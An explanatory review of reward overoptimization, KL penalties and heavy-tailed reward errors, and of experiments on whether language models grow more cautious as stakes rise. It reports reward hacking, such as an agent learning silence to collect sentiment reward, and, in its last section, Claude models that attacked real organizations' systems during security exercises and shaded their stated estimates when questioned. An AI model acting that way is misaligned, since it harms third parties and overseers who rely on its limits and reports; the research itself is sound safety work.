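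These curves also suggest what a change in stakes would do. If rewards under the default follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy's divergence is (kσ/τ)²/2, so d is proportional to k. If a developer has tuned τ to put the model exactly at the peak of the reinforcement-learning curve, doubling all rewards at the same τ leaves 61% of the gain in true quality. Multiplying the original rewards by 2.7 eliminates the gain, and tripling them makes the model worse than before training. The exact figures matter less than how soon the gain disappears, because the bell curve is a simplification and real training runs respond less sharply to the penalty.

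Gao and colleagues found that, for a given divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty's effect was like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Most of their runs had no penalty, and they used Adam, an optimizer that is insensitive to the scale of the loss. Larger rewards would probably have made little difference in the runs without a penalty, where further training carried the model past the peak in gold reward.

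*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the decline also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fit these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for reply length, which weaker models tend to exploit, didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

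### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat the true rewards of possible replies as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they prove that no method can raise the average true reward by more than

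σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of replies that are relevant to any given prompt. They also construct a method that comes within a constant factor of this limit.

The bound depends on K because a policy near its default can't be very selective. It depends on M because M comparisons cover at most 2M replies, and the best of n draws from a bell curve improves only as √(2 ln n). Once K exceeds about ln(pM), extra divergence can't improve the policy further, because the data doesn't contain the information needed to direct it.

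The test of this rule used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true reward, and proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak for each proxy was the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling could reach with n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, this peak grew in proportion to √(ln M) with an R² of 0.992, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Growth proportional to √M or M fit far worse, at 0.803 and 0.571. Growth proportional to ln M fit about as well, at 0.990, so the results for this proxy don't determine the exact shape, though √(ln M) fit better for the larger proxies. The pattern held when the labels were noisy enough to reverse a third of them, and when exponential reweighting, the ideal form of KL-regularized training, replaced best-of-n.

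The size of the rewards appears in the rule only through σ, which scales the gain but does not affect how large K should be. A developer who raises the stakes at a fixed τ therefore increases the divergence, possibly beyond what the data support. In the bell-curve case, doubling k quadruples the divergence, so ln(pM) must also quadruple. If p is 1 and a thousand comparisons were just enough before, the developer now needs a trillion.

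True quality can fall when K is too large because reward models are overconfident about replies unlike those in their data. The theory doesn't require this decline. If the proxy reward of each reply were its correct average value given the comparisons, average proxy and true reward would be equal, and the gain would level off. Aouad and colleagues mention pessimistic scores and combinations of several reward models as ways to reduce the decline. Their experiments used a model in place of human judges and reweighted fixed sets of replies without training a policy, so they don't show how closely full training on human preferences follows the rule.

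### Rare, extreme errors

Both sets of measurements concern moderate errors, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount.

The proxy reward can be written as true value plus error, where the error has some distribution under the default policy. That distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). Suppose this probability is 1/x². An agent that acts normally 99% of the time and gives replies with errors above 1,000 the other 1% adds at least 10 to its average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the default. If it instead gives replies with errors above a million one time in 100,000, it also adds at least 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats.

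| Replies used | How often | Added reward | Cost, heavy tail (1/x²) | Cost, light tail (e^(−x)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| Errors above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.00015 nats | 10 nats |

The agent can collect any amount of reward with almost no divergence from the default by going further into the tail. The true value stays at about the default's level, because the agent nearly always behaves like the default and the rare replies score highly only because the reward is wrong.

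Raising τ in proportion to the stakes doesn't help when the tail is heavy. Z in the formula for the optimal policy is then infinite at every τ, so no optimal policy exists and the agent can always do better by moving further into the tail. A KL budget doesn't remove this incentive, and Kwa and colleagues expect that true value would often end up near the default's under a budget too.

They also consider an agent that picks at random among default replies scoring above a threshold, which is effectively a quantilizer. If the error is independent of the true value and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back down to the default's, but not below it.

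The conclusion reverses if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit. Lowering τ towards zero then raises average true value without bound, so larger stakes at a fixed τ would be good for everyone. The error in the running example is different because it affects one particular option, which also has the highest reward.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case holds for two open reward models by scoring 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked like bell curves, which have light tails, although one model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for inputs with extreme scores, using a method designed to defeat safety training. A policy that used the highest-scoring input they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in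 reward, with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats.

So this kind of failure probably doesn't threaten reward models like these. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that the KL penalty explains why such training works, because the guarantee for light tails requires independent errors and real errors probably aren't. They also warn that later sources of reward may have heavier tails. Profit is a plausible example, since one fraudulent or mispriced trade can bring in more than years of ordinary business. Capping the reward prevents the failure, and a pass-or-fail reward is already capped.

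Cassidy Laidlaw and others have proposed penalizing changes in the situations an agent brings about instead of changes in its actions. Kwa and colleagues reply that a KL penalty on situations has the same weakness when errors are heavy-tailed. In 2026, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy reached a more pessimistic conclusion. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, an agent that optimizes over a very large space of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability.

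### Defaults that only imitate

A small divergence from the default doesn't make an agent safe if the default itself allows the wrong acts. Cohen and colleagues warned that a default that imitates people can allow acts those people would never take. Their experiment shows how little divergence an agent needs to exploit this.

The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral as both its default and the student. Its reward was a separate program's rating of the sentiment of each student reply, from 0 to 1. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and more of these replies fit into the 256 tokens available. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model's conversations better than the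 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behavior that the default would show about once in 22,000 conversations, which sounds strict. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond with repeated silence to a student who said "I didn't want to bother you", so the agent was probably further from real people than from the default, which models them.

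Most of the divergence came at the start. Once the conversation contained a few empty replies, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, and staying silent was nearly free. In general, if switching to some behavior costs D nats once and then earns an extra g per step for T steps, an ideal KL-regularized agent switches at least half the time when

k · g · T ≥ τ · D

With D = 10, g = 0.1 and τ = 1, this takes k = 5 over 20 steps but only k = 0.5 over 200. A long task therefore has the same effect as high stakes. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence over a task instead of the average per token, which for the same total is smaller when the task is longer.

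They used a budget because the ordinary fixed penalty they tried first had not worked. When the agent found a strategy with high enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter, and when they raised it enough to prevent that, the agent never learned anything. The rewards within reach had grown during training while τ stayed the same, which is much like raising k halfway through.

In their theory, better imitation would not solve the problem. The divergence an agent needs for near-maximal reward after some unprecedented event doesn't depend directly on how much human behavior the default has learned from. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Aouad and colleagues' rule at least lets the budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of preference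 data.

The experiment tested only part of the theory. The theorem concerns behavior that is simple because it is optimal, whereas silence was well rewarded but simple for other reasons. Silence also did no real harm. The evidence comes from one model in one artificial conversation, so it shows that a tight KL budget can permit strange behavior, but not how often it permits dangerous behavior.

The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic default, which considers every reasonably plausible model of the trusted person and gives each act the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models give Act probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and 0, and Hold the rest. The pessimistic default gives Act 0 and Hold 99%, and asks a human for help with the remaining 1% probability. No reward, however large, can then make the agent choose Act. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones,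 an agent's divergence from this default is at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting divergence from the default also limits divergence from the person.

Requests for help become rarer over time, but someone has to be available to answer them. A default that rules out everything a person might never do also rules out some good ideas that no person has had. Cohen and colleagues don't know how to compute such a default efficiently. Several separately trained models could approximate it, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might overlook the same thing.

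## Whether language models grow more careful when more is at stake

The KL penalty shapes a language model only during training. The weights are fixed afterward, so a user who writes "a mistake here would cost us $10 million" changes the prompt but not k or τ. The trained policy depends on the prompt only through the default's probabilities and the training rewards, so mentioning $10 million can change the reply in two ways. People may write more carefully about large sums, in which case a default that imitates them will too. Or the training reward may have favored different replies when the prompt mentioned large losses. If neither happened, the model replies much as it would have without the sentence. Any response to stated stakes is learned, and it could make the model either more or less careful.

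Something like the scaling result still holds for systems that draw many replies and return the one with the highest reward score, because an operator may use more draws when a decision matters more. In the running example, the best of 10 draws is Act 9.6% of the time. If the operator uses 100 draws for a decision ten times as important, that rises to 63%, and with 1,000 draws the system almost always Acts. As with over-optimized reward models, the extra draws help only if the scores are right.

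### The confidence that a penalty calls for

Most experiments on stated stakes use quiz questions, because wrong answers are easy to identify and a model can always abstain by replying "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models rarely abstain. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. They propose that test instructions should state the penalty for a wrong answer and how confident a model needs to be before it answers.

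Each of these figures determines the other. Suppose a right answer earns α, a wrong one loses β, and abstaining earns γ. A model whose answer is right with probability c can expect c·α − (1−c)·β from giving it. This is more than γ when

c > ( β + γ ) / ( α + β )

If a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ, the threshold is λ/(1+λ).

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstaining | Answer only if confidence is above |
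|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | −10 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |
| 1 | −100 | 0 | 99% |

Multiplying every payoff by the same factor k doesn't change the threshold, so a model that behaves the same way afterward isn't making a mistake. Ignoring an increase in the penalty alone would be a mistake. When every payoff is scaled up, a KL-regularized agent would still change its behavior, choosing the better of the two options more reliably as k increases.

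### Penalties that change little

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models they would lose between 0 and 100 points for a wrong answer and recorded how often the models abstained. They used three sets of questions, the hardest of which was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. The models answered nearly every question, whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

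GPT-5-nano's stated confidence, for example, averaged 51% on the hardest set. With penalties of 10 or more, the threshold for answering is at least 91%, so it should have declined most of the questions. Its decisions matched the rule only 19% of the time. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty, it scored −0.69. When the researchers applied the rule to its stated confidence, the score rose to almost zero, which is the score of a model that never answers. The same correction raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score less, from −0.78 to −0.46, because its stated confidence averaged 85% and it was often wrong.

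This result clearly shows no change, but it relies on stated confidence to measure what a model expects. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will later abstain much better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The two findings are compatible, because confidence may indicate which questions a model is most inclined to skip even if the penalty doesn't change how many it skips. But a rule that depends on stated confidence is less trustworthy if that confidence partly reflects a decision to answer.

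Models may also fail to evaluate a bet while answering a question, even when they can evaluate the bet on its own. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) included a case in which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never raise the score. On difficult science questions, models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers replaced the question with a pure gamble that had the same payoffs, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

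It helped to split the work into separate prompts for the answer, the confidence and the decision. With a penalty of 8, GPT-4o's average score on the science questions rose from −3.2 to −0.05. All the questions were multiple choice. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may combine the steps better.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) test the multiplier k most directly, in *I-CALM*. When they multiplied all the announced payoffs by a common factor, GPT-5 mini's behavior hardly changed, as the threshold formula predicts. But its behavior also hardly changed when they raised only the penalty.

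| Right / wrong / abstaining | Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never answer | 78% | 68% |

The test used short factual questions, with points that existed only in the prompt. After each abstention, the model was asked for its best guess, to show which answers it had withheld. A hundredfold penalty did not make the model more cautious. A large reward for abstaining made it much more cautious, though still less than the payoffs called for, so a general inability to abstain can't explain its insensitivity to penalties.

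### Training a model to respond

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave Gemma 27B a confidence threshold instead of a penalty for errors. The model became more cautious as the threshold rose, abstaining more often. But because the instruction stated the threshold, the experiment can't show whether the model would have worked it out from the penalty.

Developers can train models to respond more strongly to stakes. In an earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, researchers put a confidence target in each prompt and set the penalty for wrong answers to match, but the model behaved the same at every target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) attributes much of this failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of replies. The division cancels the effect of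 the penalty's size unless a group includes right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and few groups had all three.

He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down all the rewards for the highest targets, so that large penalties would not dominate training. This scaling applied equally to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so it left the threshold unchanged. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the trained model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. This is the clearest increase in caution among the quiz experiments, and it shows that a single small model, with 4 billion parameters, can learn the response. But all the training questions had checkable answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would become more careful if a user described a serious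 consequence without naming a target.

### Consequences described in words

Most users describe stakes in ordinary language. *LHAW* (2026) examined when an agent stops to ask its user for missing information. The agent asked most often when the information was critical to the outcome and the prompt described a supervisor who didn't want it to guess. It asked less when the details were optional or the user was a busy executive. The agent was more cautious when the missing information mattered more, but the prompt describing the executive also told it to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, so some of the effect is obedience to that instruction.

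Wording can also change how often a model hedges. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), GPT-OSS-20B hedged in three or four of 24 runs per condition (12.5% to 16.7%) when the prompt promised praise for caution, and in one of 24 (4.2%) when it promised praise for confidence. The experiment did not vary the consequences of an error.

*Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) found a direction in a model's internal activity that distinguished high-stakes prompts from low-stakes ones. Strengthening it made the model more cautious even about buying a laptop, urging the user to consider long-term financial goals. Weakening it made advice on serious decisions more directive. This fits the idea that models learn a style for important topics. But these results concern wording, and a model can add "carefully" to a reply without recommending a safer choice.

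*ContextAdapt* (2026) compared 12 models on matched high-stakes and low-stakes scenarios. The models behaved appropriately 93.7% of the time when the stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low. On confidentiality toward individuals, however, appropriate behavior fell from 95.9% at low stakes to 81.0% at high stakes, because the models disclosed more. Someone who thinks a friend is in danger might also disclose more, so it's debatable whether disclosing or keeping the confidence was more careful. Scenarios with higher stakes also differ in other details that could affect the replies.

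*Context Over Content* (2026) avoids that problem by adding one sentence about consequences and leaving everything else alone. The models judged other models' replies, and one version of the sentence said that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. The judges became more lenient, though a careful judge should become stricter when a mistake would harm more people. The comparison shows that the sentence caused the change, but not why. The models may have treated deployment as a reward for the candidate rather than a risk to the public.

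### Lotteries from ten dollars to ten million

Lotteries allow a cleaner test of scale if the odds stay the same. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) used payoffs from single digits to thousands but changed the probabilities along with them, so it can't separate the effect of payoff size from that of probability. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) kept the odds even and varied the average payoff from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average payoff, and they looked for the sure amount that a model treated as equal in value to the gamble.

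| Model | Share of the average given up for certainty, at $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 8B | close to 0% | close to 0% |

The four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose, and the two smaller open-weight models did not change. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, would accept about $7.6 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million, which is worth $10 million on average. The KL formula doesn't predict this, because a KL-regularized agent with an even default would switch from the gamble to the sure amount at the average payoff at every scale. The switch would only get sharper as k rose.

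The increase is also much smaller than a fixed θ would imply. The models know the odds here, so their caution reflects risk aversion rather than doubt about the odds, but the same exponential formula can describe it. An agent that followed the formula with a fixed θ and gave up 5% at $10 would give up 33% at $100 and nearly 50% at $10,000. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up the human tendency to be more risk averse with larger sums, or that safety training may have made them more careful about serious consequences. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

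The models also played gambles for tokens and were then told what the tokens would determine, such as money for a person or computing power for an AI. Of 42 comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, and 18 of those were toward caution. The stated consequences had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models were more careful when playing for a person, even when no consequence was stated. Kimi K3 valued a gamble worth 10 tokens on average at 9.6 when playing for itself and 7.8 when playing for a human.

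In realistic scenarios, most models picked the option with the higher average. Claude Opus 5 was the main exception. Asked to invest a teachers' pension fund, it chose a guaranteed 6% return over an even chance of 2% or 12%, and wrote that a shortfall would harm people who couldn't easily recover from it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk averse about the pension fund, but not in most other scenarios. A developer therefore can't infer a model's caution in one setting from its caution in another.

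None of these tests used real money. The gambles also had even odds, whereas the most worrying decisions involve a small chance of a very large loss. When a model turns down a $10 million gamble, the reason may be risk aversion, or it may be that the model assigns less value to the last few million dollars than to the first few.

### When the systems were real

Evidence about real consequences is thin, and the best of it comes from accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July, Anthropic had attributed the first three cases largely to the models' sincere belief that everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that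 the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief and that they had pursued the task recklessly.

To find out what the models had responded to, the researchers edited the records of three incidents and let each model continue from the edited point.

| Model | Change to the record | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | Continued about 45% of the time, as before |
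| Claude Mythos 5 | Explicit notice that the system was real | Never continued by the original route |
| Internal research model | A real company's name replaced with a fictitious one | Stopped in 0% of runs instead of 5.5% |
| Internal research model | Its reasoning made to state that the target was real | Stopped in every run |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was real | Acted on the target in 67% of runs instead of 69% |
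| Claude Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was forbidden | Acted on the target in 23% of runs instead of 69% |

The internal model's caution depended on what it believed was at stake, but it rarely stopped unless the researchers inserted the conclusion into its reasoning. Mythos 5 is harder to interpret, because the partial signs raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead as often as before. Opus 4.7 already described its target as real, and its behavior depended on whether it had permission.

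Mythos 5's behavior was wrong by the standard of the abstention threshold. At one point the researchers asked it how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. Being 95% sure that an action is harmless justifies the action only if the possible harm is less than 19 times the gain, and success in an exercise is a small gain compared with the harm of attacking a stranger's system. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%, though it added that its next step was not the harmful one.

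These experiments varied whether the harm was real or whether the model had permission, but never how large the harm would be. They show that some models respond to the difference between real and simulated harm, but they did not test whether models grow more careful as real harm grows. The replays also started partway through a run, so a model may have been continuing behavior already in the record. In addition, the researchers relied heavily on language models to grade the results.

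Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran newer models through it from the beginning. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such an action only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test can't show what they would have done had the harm been real.
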